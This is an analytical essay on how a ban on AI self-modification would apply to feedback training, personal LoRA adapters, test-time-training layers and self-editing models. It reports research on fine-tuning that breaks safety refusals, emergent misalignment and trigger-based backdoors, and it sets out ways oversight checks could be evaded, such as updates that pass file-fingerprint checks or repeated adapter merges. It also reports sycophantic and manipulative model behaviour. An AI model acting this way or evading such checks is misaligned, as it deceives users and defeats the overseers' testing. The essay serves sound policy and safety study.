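*Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes a method that sorts each message before training on it. Suppose a user replies to an explanation by correcting a fact, asking for a comparison with a kitchen, and requesting an unrelated poem. The model separates these and labels each one. The correction is a "Fix", because every valid answer to the original question needs it. The kitchen comparison is a "Spec", because it suits this user but other valid answers could leave it out. The poem is "Null", so the model doesn't learn from it.

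Two adapters then learn different things. One learns the Fixes as default behaviour, and the other learns when an answer needs an optional refinement. In simplified form, the training for Fixes minimises

$$D_{KL}(p^{G} \,\|\, p^{H}) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(p^{G} \,\|\, p^{B})$$

where D_KL measures how far apart two sets of word probabilities are. The model in training has probabilities p^G and can't see the feedback. The original model has probabilities p^H when it can see the Fix and p^B when it can't. The first term teaches the model to answer as if it had seen the correction, while the second keeps it close to its original behaviour, and λ sets the balance.

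This approach should filter out vague compliments, because they don't describe any property that an answer needs. It may not filter out a false correction that the model accepts as true. It also gives the system a larger part in its own training, because although the user writes the message, an unchanged copy of the model interprets it and determines whether the system learns from it.

### Users, developer or model

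| | Tay | BlenderBot 3x | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Unknown, perhaps only stored conversations | The model's weights, lastingly | The model's weights, until the rollback |
| Who starts the update | Unknown | Meta's researchers | OpenAI |
| Training signal | Unknown, perhaps users' messages | A reward model's labels, based on ratings by paid workers and users | Several rewards, including users' thumbs |
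| Measured gain | None published | Good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4% | No figures, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it |
| Testing before use | User studies and stress tests before launch, with none reported for later changes | Paid workers rated replies from each round | Automated, expert and safety tests, and an A/B test |

**The users modify the chatbot.** They supply the signal, and the update would be different without them. This answer fits Tay best, because some people set out to make it offensive. It fits BlenderBot 3x less well, because paid workers and a reward model decided which replies were good. With GPT-4o, people who clicked thumbs-up were rating one answer, and nobody asked them whether ChatGPT should become more flattering for everyone.

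If a ban treated users as the ones who modify the chatbot, millions of people could be responsible for an update they never knew about, and the company that ran the update could blame them. A narrower rule could still penalise people who deliberately sabotage a system's training.

**The developer modifies the chatbot.** The developer chooses the objective, filters the data, runs the training and releases the result. Microsoft and OpenAI both accepted responsibility for what went wrong. *Bot authoring is not tool building* (Bryson, 2016) contrasted Microsoft's response with that of a bot author who insisted he wasn't responsible for what his Twitter bots did. The developer's role is clearest with BlenderBot 3x, where Meta's researchers made decisions at every stage. Microsoft certainly built and released Tay, but it may not have chosen each change.

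If the developer counts as the one modifying the chatbot, a ban has someone to hold responsible, much as European and American product rules place duties on providers. But it also means that Meta and OpenAI, not the chatbots themselves, modified BlenderBot 3 and GPT-4o, with the human approval and assistance that the IDAIS statement on red lines requires. A ban that applied only to self-modification would therefore allow both updates. The GPT-4o case also shows that approval is a weak safeguard if the people giving it rely on tests that can't detect the problem.

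**The model modifies itself.** Its answers determine what users react to, and training can teach it to give answers that draw rewarded reactions. Williams and colleagues' experiment is a strong example, because the model learned to treat susceptible users differently without being told to by them or the researchers. BlenderBot 3x partly fits too, since it was trained on its predecessor's replies. Tay fits if its own posts affected later ones, but Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether they did.

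Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) argue in *Tay is you* that responsibility can't fall directly on bots because it requires agency and rationality. Nor can anyone fine or imprison a chatbot. The model's influence on an update is better treated as a reason to test the update more carefully than as a reason to hold the model responsible. That is the purpose of an own-output test, which would cover GPT-4o's update if answers that users rate counted as the model's own output.

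Neff and Nagy reject a choice between these answers and describe agency in Tay's case as "symbiotic", produced by people and technology together. This reasonably explains how Tay's posts came about, but a ban has to apply to someone who could have acted differently. For BlenderBot 3 and GPT-4o, that is the developer, which could have changed the reward, delayed the release or restored an earlier version.

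It is less clear who modifies the kind of system Kongsilp has in mind, which would train overnight on a person's own phone and keep their data there. The developer would write the training procedure but might never see the data or test the resulting weights. The phone's owner would supply the feedback and the hardware, probably without knowing what the model had learned.

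## Personal adapters added to an unchanged model

A system can train overnight on its owner's phone without changing the model the developer released. Kongsilp's simulations trained only an adapter's added weights, and many researchers now personalise language models this way. A ban could exempt such training through a safe harbour, a rule that permits an activity if it meets stated conditions. The released model stays the same, which makes the exemption seem reasonable, but users get their answers from the model and the adapter together.

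### How a low-rank adapter works

The leading method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. A matrix W multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text being processed, and passes the result to the next stage. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in W. LoRA freezes them and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

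$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapter has rank 8. A condenses the 4,096 input numbers into 8, and B expands those 8 into 4,096 corrections to the output. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count, which here comes to

$$r\,(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}) = 8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$$

W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million weights, so the adapter adds 0.4% as many. Training applies gradient steps only to A and B. B starts at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like the original.

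A rank-1 adapter on a tiny model shows what the restriction means. Suppose W passes two numbers through unchanged, A = (1, −1) and B = (0.1, 0.2). For the input (3, 1), A produces 3 − 1 = 2, and B turns this into corrections of 0.2 and 0.4, so the output is (3.2, 1.4). For the input (1, 1), A produces 0, so the adapter leaves the output unchanged. An adapter can therefore alter a model's behaviour on some inputs but not others, which makes testing harder.

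Developers can run an adapter in two ways. They can add BA to W once, so the model runs as fast as before, and later subtract BA and add another adapter's product. Or they can keep W and BA separate and calculate both terms for every request. Either way, each adapter takes little storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced a fine-tuned checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions would need 354 GB, including the base model, instead of 35 TB.

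### One adapter for each user

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Tan, Zeng and colleagues gave each user a private adapter on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They trained each adapter on one user's past behaviour and tested the method on the 100 users with the longest histories, in tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines. Film-tagging accuracy rose from 47.8% without personalisation to 60.0%, but headlines barely improved.

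Much of this gain was available without changing any weights. When the researchers put four relevant items from a user's history into the prompt, film-tagging accuracy reached 62.2%, and using both methods raised it to 64.5%. The adapter had a clearer advantage when the history had little to do with the request. In predicting which paper a researcher would cite, putting an irrelevant item in the prompt reduced accuracy from 65.9% to 62.6%, but an adapter trained on irrelevant history reached 68.3%.

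*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) found that stating a user's preferences in the prompt worked about as well as using those preferences to choose among answers from different models. Banning personal adapters would therefore not end personalisation, though some users would get worse results.

A service with many users has to switch between their adapters quickly. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes software that keeps one copy of the base model on the graphics processor and all the adapters in the computer's main memory. The software calculates Wx for many users' requests together, then adds each user's correction. Meanwhile, it predicts which adapters the waiting requests will need and loads them in advance. One processor could serve thousands of adapters.

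*PLUME* (2026) points out that storage still becomes a problem with millions of users. In one set-up described in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), a private adapter has 4.19 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a million such adapters would take up about 8.4 TB. Sui and colleagues found that users' adapters overlap considerably. Thirty-two directions learned from some users' adapters captured 54% to 68% of the change in other users' adapters. The researchers therefore trained a shared bank of components on many users and fitted only eight numbers for each new user. This approach beat Tan and colleagues' method and seven other baselines on every measure.

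*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) eliminates training for individual users. It inserts a short code for each user between two shared matrices, B and A, and a separate network infers that code from the user's past interactions. Anyone applying the weight-change test would have to decide whether these few inferred numbers count as weights.

Google researchers have moved the creation of the adapter onto the phone. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork uses the phone's language model to read examples of a user's writing, then produces an adapter for that model. The phone runs no gradient steps, because they would need too much memory. In tests on product reviews and Reddit posts, the adapters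 made the output more like the user's own writing for more than three-quarters of users in almost every set-up.

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty defines training as a process that optimises parameters, so its definition may not cover this method. The phone acquires new parameters, but arguably nothing on it optimises them.

*Small Is Enough* (2026) describes an adapter with a narrower purpose, which is to rewrite AI-edited text in the user's style. It is trained on pairs of passages, with a machine-styled version as the input and the user's original as the target. An own-output test that applied to machine-written text anywhere in the training data would cover this adapter, even though its purpose is to remove the machine's style.

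Companies are also selling this approach to organisations. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the co-founders of Engram, a startup founded in 2025, say it trains adapters on a team's documents, conversations and feedback, and works with partners including Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. Its first product lets other companies' agents use knowledge learned from large shared workspaces, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. The co-founders started with teams because teams have more material, but they also want to train models for individuals.

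| | Tan and colleagues' adapters | Augenstein and colleagues' adapters | Engram's team adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One user's adapter, lastingly | One user's adapter, until the phone generates another | One team's adapter, lastingly |
| Who starts the update | The researchers, though users could do it themselves | The phone, once or infrequently | Engram, through continual training |
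| Training signal | The user's past behaviour | The user's writing, interpreted by a network trained on other people | The team's documents, conversations and feedback |
| Measured gain | Film-tagging accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.0% | Closer to the user's writing for most users in two of three tasks | Up to 100 times fewer tokens, according to a co-founder |
| Testing before use | Accuracy tests on 100 users | Tests of the method on new users, with none reported for each phone's adapter | None reported |

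### The case for a safe harbour

An inspector can verify that the base model is unchanged. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the released file, and anyone with access to the service's copy can check that it matches. The base model's earlier test results therefore stay valid, whereas each new Composer checkpoint needs its own tests.

Adapters are also easy to remove. A service that keeps its adapters separate can stop loading a bad one instead of restoring an earlier version of the whole model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the service has added the adapter to W, subtracting it may leave small rounding errors, so the service should keep an untouched copy of W.

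A private adapter affects only one person's copy of the model. If it learned to flatter, it would mislead only its owner, whereas the flattering GPT-4o update affected ChatGPT's users in general. Some spam filters already adapt to one person in this way, by learning what that person considers junk mail.

However, an isolated adapter could learn harmful behaviour more easily than a shared model. Williams and colleagues' model had to learn to recognise the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement. An adapter trained only on such a user's ratings wouldn't need to, and no ratings from sensible users would counteract what it learned. The developer might never find out, particularly if the data stayed on the user's phone.

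### Small adapters with broad effects

The main objection to a safe harbour is that a small set of weights can have large effects. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) reports that low-rank adapters match full training in more cases than expected. A company could probably put much of Composer's live training into an adapter shared by all its users. If the law exempted every adapter, the company could keep updating its product without restriction and truthfully claim that the base model had never changed.

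Researchers have known since at least 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) studied Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on just ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, broke down GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the models' safety training, though less severely, so a user can make a model less safe without meaning to. These models are now old, and the study concerned fine-tuning in general rather than small adapters.

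Fine-tuning can also cause bad behaviour far beyond the subject of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

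Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

Betley and colleagues used rank-32 adapters for the open models in their study. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter trained on bad advice. On a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 numbers. It can push the model's internal calculations in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. One plausible explanation is that the original model already represents something like a general tendency to cause harm, and the adapter only has to strengthen it.

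*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether emergent misalignment and its reversal are robust. The researchers train models on harmful, then sound, then harmful financial advice, or in the opposite order. They compare a single rank-1 adapter with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. This design resembles the training of a personal adapter more closely than a single training run does, because an adapter that keeps learning may receive good and bad examples in turn.

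Even honest training on harmless facts can have side effects. *User as Engram* (2026) trained adapters on invented facts about 20 users. On a base model with 1.2 billion parameters, the average error on unrelated text more than tripled, and 17 of the 20 users' models got worse. The effect was much smaller on models already trained to follow instructions, where reasoning got worse for at most 20% of users. The paper proposes a rival method that changes a much smaller part of the model's behaviour, so the researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in adapters, but the damage to the small model was substantial.

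A rule that applied only to training above a set amount of computation would miss harmful adapters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, reports that training one misaligned adapter took 20 to 75 minutes on a single H100-class chip. Even at the chip's full speed, 75 minutes of training would use about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

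### Merging, sharing and pooling

The arguments from verification and deletion assume that the adapter stays separate from the base model. But Hu and colleagues' method also lets a developer merge the adapter into the base permanently and then train another adapter on the result. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* uses this procedure to study whether a misaligned model can recover. The researchers merge the misaligned adapter into the base, then train a new adapter on good examples. Deleting the second adapter would restore the misaligned model, not the original.

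Repeated merging also defeats a limit on rank. Each rank-8 adapter can change a matrix in only eight independent directions, but the next one can use eight different directions. After n merges, the total change is

$$\Delta W = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \cdots + B_nA_n$$

and its rank can be as high as 8n. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a maximum rank of 4,096, so 512 merges could in principle produce any change that full training could. A service that merged one adapter every night would reach that point in about 17 months.

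Sharing adapters weakens the argument that each one affects only one user. By 2023, people had created hundreds of thousands of low-rank adapters for language and image models, according to Sheng and colleagues. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes Per-Pcs, a system in which users share pieces of their adapters and assemble new ones from them. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways of mixing several adapters and of training them across many people's devices. Biderman, one of Engram's co-founders, hopes workers who change jobs will be able to take some of their models' learned skills with them, without taking the company's secrets.

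An adapter shared within a team has a smaller version of the same problem. If it learns from a manager's private notes, it might reveal them in an answer to a colleague, even though the service blocks that colleague from opening them.

Personal data can also enter the base model before anyone trains a private adapter. Tan and colleagues first trained a shared adapter on other users' data and merged it into Llama, so the "unchanged" base beneath each private adapter already differed from the model Meta released. *PLUME* describes the shared adapter in this approach as learning from all users, including those who later receive private ones. In that case, deleting a private adapter would not remove what the shared adapter had learned from that adapter's user. If a company repeats the shared stage for each new version, private use gradually changes the model for everyone.

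### Conditions that could make it hold

A limit on adapter size is easy to check but does little to prevent harm. Rank-1 adapters can cause broad misalignment, while *PLUME* reports that Tan and colleagues' method works much less well when private adapters have a low rank. A strict limit could therefore make legitimate personalisation worse without stopping dangerous changes. Developers could also get around it by putting most of the learning into shared components, as Sui and colleagues did for efficiency, so the limit would have to count those components too. A size limit is more useful for keeping adapters easy to store and inspect than for measuring risk.

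Limits on sharing and merging protect the features that justify the exemption. An adapter could qualify only while it serves the person whose data trained it. If a company offered the adapter to other people, used parts of it in their adapters, or merged it into a base model they use, the result would count as a new release and need its own tests. The rule could still let a service merge an adapter temporarily for speed if the service kept the original weights. Team adapters would need a separate category, with a maximum number of users and controls on what each user can learn from them.

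Testing must cover the base and adapter together, because a clean result for the base is little evidence about the combined model. Thoroughly testing every adapter would be expensive. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* uses 960 answers per model for its broad test of misalignment, so the same test on a million users' adapters would require 960 million answers. A service could instead run a short automatic test after every update and a longer one on a random sample of adapters. With a hypernetwork, the developer could generate and test adapters for many test users before release, though people unlike those users might still get an adapter that behaves differently. If the data had to stay on the phone, the phone could run the test and block any adapter that failed.

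These tests would still miss some problems. Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so a test without the trigger would not detect the misalignment. Testing is also harder when adapters are combined. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) examines which adapters are requested together in image-generation services. If a service let users combine any two of 1,000 adapters, there would be 499,500 pairs to test. A safe harbour could reasonably exclude untested combinations and require the service to switch off an adapter as soon as its owner or the developer reported a problem.

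## Models whose parameters change while they answer

A personal adapter normally changes between conversations, when someone trains it on saved data. In some newer networks, certain layers train during the conversation, on each piece of text as it arrives. These changes usually disappear when the conversation ends. Several released language models contain such layers, so a ban on changing an AI's parameters could apply to them every time they answer a question.

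### A gradient step for each token

A language model has to keep track of the text it has processed so far. Most models do this with attention, which stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key that serves as a label and a value that holds the content. To retrieve information, the model produces a query and compares it with all the stored keys. As the text gets longer, the model has more keys and values to store and search. Recurrent layers instead compress everything into a state of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail.

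Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed a recurrent layer whose state is itself a small model. The layer trains this small model on the text as it reads. In the simplest version of these test-time training (TTT) layers, the state is a matrix W, and each token x changes it by

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

This is an ordinary gradient step. The loss measures how badly W predicts the token's value from its key:

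$$\ell(W; x_t) = \| W k_t - v_t \|^2$$

Suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix of zeros, the key is k = (1, 0) and the value is v = (2, 1). The prediction Wk is (0, 0), so the loss is 2² + 1² = 5. The gradient is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ, and a step with η = ½ gives

$$W_1 = v k^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer reads the memory by multiplying W₁ by a query. The query (1, 0) returns the stored value, (2, 1), while (0, 1) returns (0, 0) because the memory holds nothing under that label.

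A later token might have the same key but the value (0, 3), perhaps because a character in a story has moved to another city. W₁ predicts (2, 1), which is wrong by (−2, 2). The next step corrects the error, so the key now returns (0, 3) instead of the old value.

The matrices that turn tokens into keys, values and queries are trained before release and then stay fixed. W starts from the same value for every new text, so what it learns from one user's text doesn't carry over to another's. Sun and colleagues describe W as the weights of a model, but also as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". Their sample code fits the second description, because it registers the fixed matrices as parameters but treats W as an ordinary variable.

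The researchers tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on books and measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. Perplexity kept falling as the context grew to 32,000 tokens in models with TTT layers, while Mamba, a well-known recurrent model, stopped improving after 16,000. Much of the benefit came from the repeated training. When the layer calculated every gradient from its starting weights, perplexity was 14.05. Calculating gradients from weights updated every 16 tokens reduced it to 12.35, the largest gain from any single design change.

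### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

Google researchers gave the inner model a more elaborate training procedure. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a memory that is a small neural network with weights M. It trains on the same key-and-value loss, by the rule

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t g_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the current token, calculated with the memory's previous weights. It measures surprise, since it is large when the memory predicts a token's value badly. The learning rate θ sets how strongly a surprising token changes the memory. Momentum, controlled by η, carries part of the previous change forward, so the memory also keeps what follows a surprising event. The forgetting rate α is the fraction of the memory that each step erases. The network calculates θ, η and α from the text, having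 learned before release when to remember and when to forget.

Suppose the model updates a single weight, M, which starts at 0. The key and value are both 1, and the step size θ is 0.1. The loss is (M − 1)², so its gradient is −2 and the step raises M to 0.2. The next token is unsurprising, so its gradient is zero. If the momentum coefficient η is 0.5 and the forgetting rate α is 0.1, momentum adds 0.1 and forgetting removes 0.02, which raises M to 0.28.

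Titans combines this memory with attention to recent text and with learned parameters that stay fixed during use. Behrouz and colleagues call the fixed parameters "persistent memory", which could mislead anyone drafting a rule about persistent changes, because they don't change.

The largest versions had 760 million parameters. The best two averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a same-sized transformer, the standard attention-based design. The advantage was much greater when the models had to find one item in a long text. In one such test with 16,000 tokens, a Titans model succeeded 95.2% of the time and the earlier TTT model 0%. Removing the ability to forget lowered the memory module's long-context accuracy from 92.7% to 85.6%.

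*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, notes that the original paper's results were hard to reproduce because the paper came without code and did not fully specify several design choices.

### Hope and the research of 2026

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a released language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new long-term ones. In a standard transformer, attention adapts to every token while the other weights never change in use. Nested Learning treats these as two extremes and adds update speeds between them. One part of a model might update after every token, another after every thousand and a third after every million. The parts that update often would adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slower parts would keep knowledge for longer.

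The team's model, Hope, combines such a range of memories with what the paper calls a "self-modifying" version of Titans, which learns its own update rule. This component couples five memories, according to *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts it to images. They store content, produce keys and values, and control the learning rate and how much the model retains. Reading a passage changes what the memory contains, as in a TTT layer, but it also changes how Hope will learn from the next passage.

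Behrouz and colleagues report promising results in language modelling, long texts and continual learning, including learning a new language and answering questions about new documents. *VisionHOPE* found that unrestricted self-modification hindered stability in image models, and added a scheme to control the size of each step. This is some evidence that a network free to change its own learning rule won't necessarily keep getting better at learning.

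*Nested Learning* also argues for dropping the division between training and use, so that a model would manage its knowledge continually. A rule about weights that change "after release" assumes this division exists.

Most TTT research in 2026 keeps the division but changes which weights learn or what they learn from. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier method, In-Place TTT, that updates weight matrices the model already has instead of adding a separate memory. Those weights were set in pretraining, so it is harder to call them temporary state. The paper's own method trains the same matrices to predict the model's internal representation of the next position in the prompt. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) lets all layers of a network read and write one shared memory. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) adds questions to training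 before release so that the fixed weights learn what the memory will later need.

The own-output test would cover nearly all these designs. The model computes both the key and the value, so it supplies its own training target. As it writes an answer, its words pass through the same layers and change the memory. No person judges these updates, but most of these systems use them only to remember the current text, which attention does in a different way.

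### The delta rule in released models

Linear attention is a cheaper relative of attention that simply adds each new entry to a matrix. In the example of the moving character, the key would return (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4), a mixture of the old and new values. The delta rule avoids this by first subtracting what the memory already returns:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t (S_{t-1} k_t - v_t) k_t^\top$$

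*OSDN* (2026) shows that this rule is one step of gradient descent on the loss ½‖Sk − v‖². With β = 1, the step is the same as the TTT calculation above. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review, derives the rule in the same way. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) adds a gate that shrinks old entries and describes the state S as a "(fast) weight matrix" that gradient descent optimises at test time.

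Released models use these layers. Qwen's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B combines Gated DeltaNet with gated attention. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, 36 of its 48 layers are Gated DeltaNet layers and the other 12 are attention layers. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a released 48-billion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention, an extension of Gated DeltaNet. The paper describes the underlying rule as online gradient descent and the forgetting gate as a form of weight decay, a standard training technique.

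Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, has since used the design on a much larger scale. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. It uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers, and the November update, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69.

On a literal reading, the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty covers these models, because it counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters as training. Under that definition, each message sent to Kimi K3 would start a training run. The draft's exclusion for prompting might not exempt these models, since it applies to methods that leave the parameters unchanged.

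The draft's compute limits would prevent most of the absurdity in practice, but a ban with no minimum size would not. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to SGLang, which makes software for running the model. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, reading a 100,000-token conversation takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Even if all of that counted as training, it would take about 480,000 such conversations to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. Adding them up would also make less sense than adding up Composer's training cycles, because each conversation starts afresh instead of building on the last.

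Whether S is a parameter is unsettled. It isn't in the developer's released checkpoint, and it lasts only as long as the text. But it is a table of numbers that a learning procedure adjusts and that helps determine the output, which is close to how California's SB 53 defines a model weight. Researchers describe it as both parameters and state. For example, *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the same numbers as an inner learner's parameters, as fast weights and as a recurrent state.

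### Gradient descent without a weight

Exempting fast weights wouldn't settle how to define self-modification, because attention can reproduce a gradient step without changing any stored weight.

Suppose a prompt gives two examples, in which 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, and asks about 3. A model with one weight could start at zero and take a gradient step on half the average squared error. With a learning rate of 0.4, the weight becomes 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. A linear attention layer can instead compare the question with each example and add up the answers:

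$$0.2 \times \left[\,2 \times (1 \times 3) + 4 \times (2 \times 3)\,\right] = 6$$

The two calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order, and only the first produces a new weight.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this equivalence for one layer of linear attention and then checked whether training would find it. They trained small attention-only networks on random linear problems, usually with ten examples in each prompt. A single trained layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent, although nobody had programmed it to do so. It had only learned to predict well.

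Most of this evidence comes from simplified attention and simple problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expect it to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from prompts. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a different optimisation method that also uses the loss's curvature. This dispute matters less to drafters than to researchers if the definition includes "other learning methods", as the treaty draft's does.

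Sun and colleagues proved that even standard attention fits their framework, because it is equivalent to a learner that stores its training examples instead of weights. A definition based purely on the mathematics could therefore cover any chatbot that follows examples in its prompt. But a definition based on what engineers call a parameter would let a developer avoid it by renaming weights as state.

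### New weights in an unchanged file

*In-Cell Learning* creates the opposite difficulty, because it changes a model's behaviour lastingly while the file the developer released stays the same.

Many developers compress models by rounding each weight and storing it as one of 16 codes, together with a scale shared by a group of weights. If the nearest storable values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, every number between 0.45 and 0.55 has the same code as 0.5. The method trains the weight only within that range, so rounding it again gives the original code. If training moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.53, the operator keeps the difference, 0.03, in a separate file and can subtract it at any time.

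The researchers wrote new facts into published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, which then recalled 83% to 99% of those facts. In their largest test, on a 27-billion-parameter model, all 24 billion weights they constrained rounded back to their original codes. They stress that the model people use is still a different function, so the original model's test results don't carry over to it.

Successive updates interfered with each other. After five later updates, a model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first task, but replaying some of the earlier material raised this to 84.8%. Each update also used up some of the space between codes. In one sequence of six tasks on an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of a new task that the model learned fell from 76% to 38%. Recompressing the updated model restores the space but changes some of the codes, which creates a new file.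 Each recompression lowered general benchmark scores by an average of 0.8 points.

An inspector who compared the released file's fingerprint with that of the operator's copy would find no change. The same check would pass if a private adapter were stored between sessions, though the adapter's extra weights at least look like an addition. A rule about changed weights has to apply to the weights the running model uses, whatever file they came from.

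| | Kimi K3 | Titans | In-Cell Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Fast weights in 69 of 93 layers, normally for one conversation | The memory network's weights, for one text | The running model's weights, lastingly |
| Who starts the update | Anyone who sends text | Anyone who supplies text | The operator |
| Training signal | Keys and values that the model computes from the text | Keys and values that the model computes from the text | Documents that the operator chooses |
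| Measured gain | No figure for these updates alone | 52.5% on eight tests, against 48.6% for a transformer | 83% to 99% of new facts recalled |
| Testing before use | Benchmarks of the released model, with none for each conversation's weights | Benchmarks of research models | Benchmarks, and a check that the weights round back to the original codes |

### Counting only what persists after the session

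One fix would be to count a change only if it outlasts the session. Kimi K3 and Titans could then update their fast weights, provided the service discarded them afterwards. An In-Cell update, Composer's retraining and an adapter that trains overnight would all count. The rule fits the purpose of a ban reasonably well, since an error that disappears with the conversation can't accumulate over months. An inspector could check compliance by looking at what the service saves and reloads, without deciding whether a matrix is a weight or a state.

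Services already save some of this state. When a request begins with text that a model has recently processed, a cache lets the service reuse the earlier work. Kimi (2026) reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding on its own service and says it had to develop a new caching method for K3's delta layers. A cached state outlasts the request that produced it, but the service could rebuild it by reading the same text again. The rule could exempt state that the service can recompute from the text of the current request.

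The exemption shouldn't cover a service that saves the fast weights on Monday evening and loads them on Tuesday without Monday's text. In the August 2026 essay *Pathway to continual learning*, polymath707 proposes making K3's state persistent so that the model learns continually. This would require no new learning rule. But such a state could hold only a limited amount. In *Kimi Linear*, each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, has keys and values of 128 numbers, so its state is a 128 × 128 matrix with 16,384 numbers. That is a quarter of the size of the rank-8 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

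The rule would still have two gaps. It would not count changes in an agent that worked for a year in one unbroken session, so it would need a maximum session length. An agent could also write notes before its session ended and read them at the start of the next, which would restore some of what it had learned even if the service deleted every fast weight. Extending the rule to everything that persists would close this second gap, but it would also treat a saved to-do list as self-modification.

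Another fix would count only what passes from one user to another. This would exempt personal adapters and cover the GPT-4o update, Composer's live training and most ad rankers. It reflects how many people a bad update could harm, but it does little to limit capability. An AI company could let a research agent learn from its own work for a year, which is close to what the proposed bans are meant to prevent, and nothing would pass between users because the company would be the only user. The fix could also cover harmless cases. If thousands of requests began with the same public instructions, a cached state would pass between users even though the model had learned nothing from their requests.

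Persistence is therefore a better criterion than sharing for whether a change counts as self-modification, but sharing is more useful for deciding how much testing a lasting change needs.

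## Models that write their own training data

Kimi K3's fast weights learn from whatever text a user sends. Researchers have also built models that write their own training text, and some of these also choose part of the training procedure. These systems come closest to the plain meaning of self-modification, although a person still starts the process in nearly all of them.

### How SEAL learns to write notes

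In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues describe SEAL, a method developed at MIT. They compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of statements that follow from the passage. Training on these statements is meant to store the passage's facts in the model's weights.

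SEAL tests each set of notes in four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it.
2. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the passage and the notes, using a low-rank adapter.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The copy's score determines the reward for the notes.

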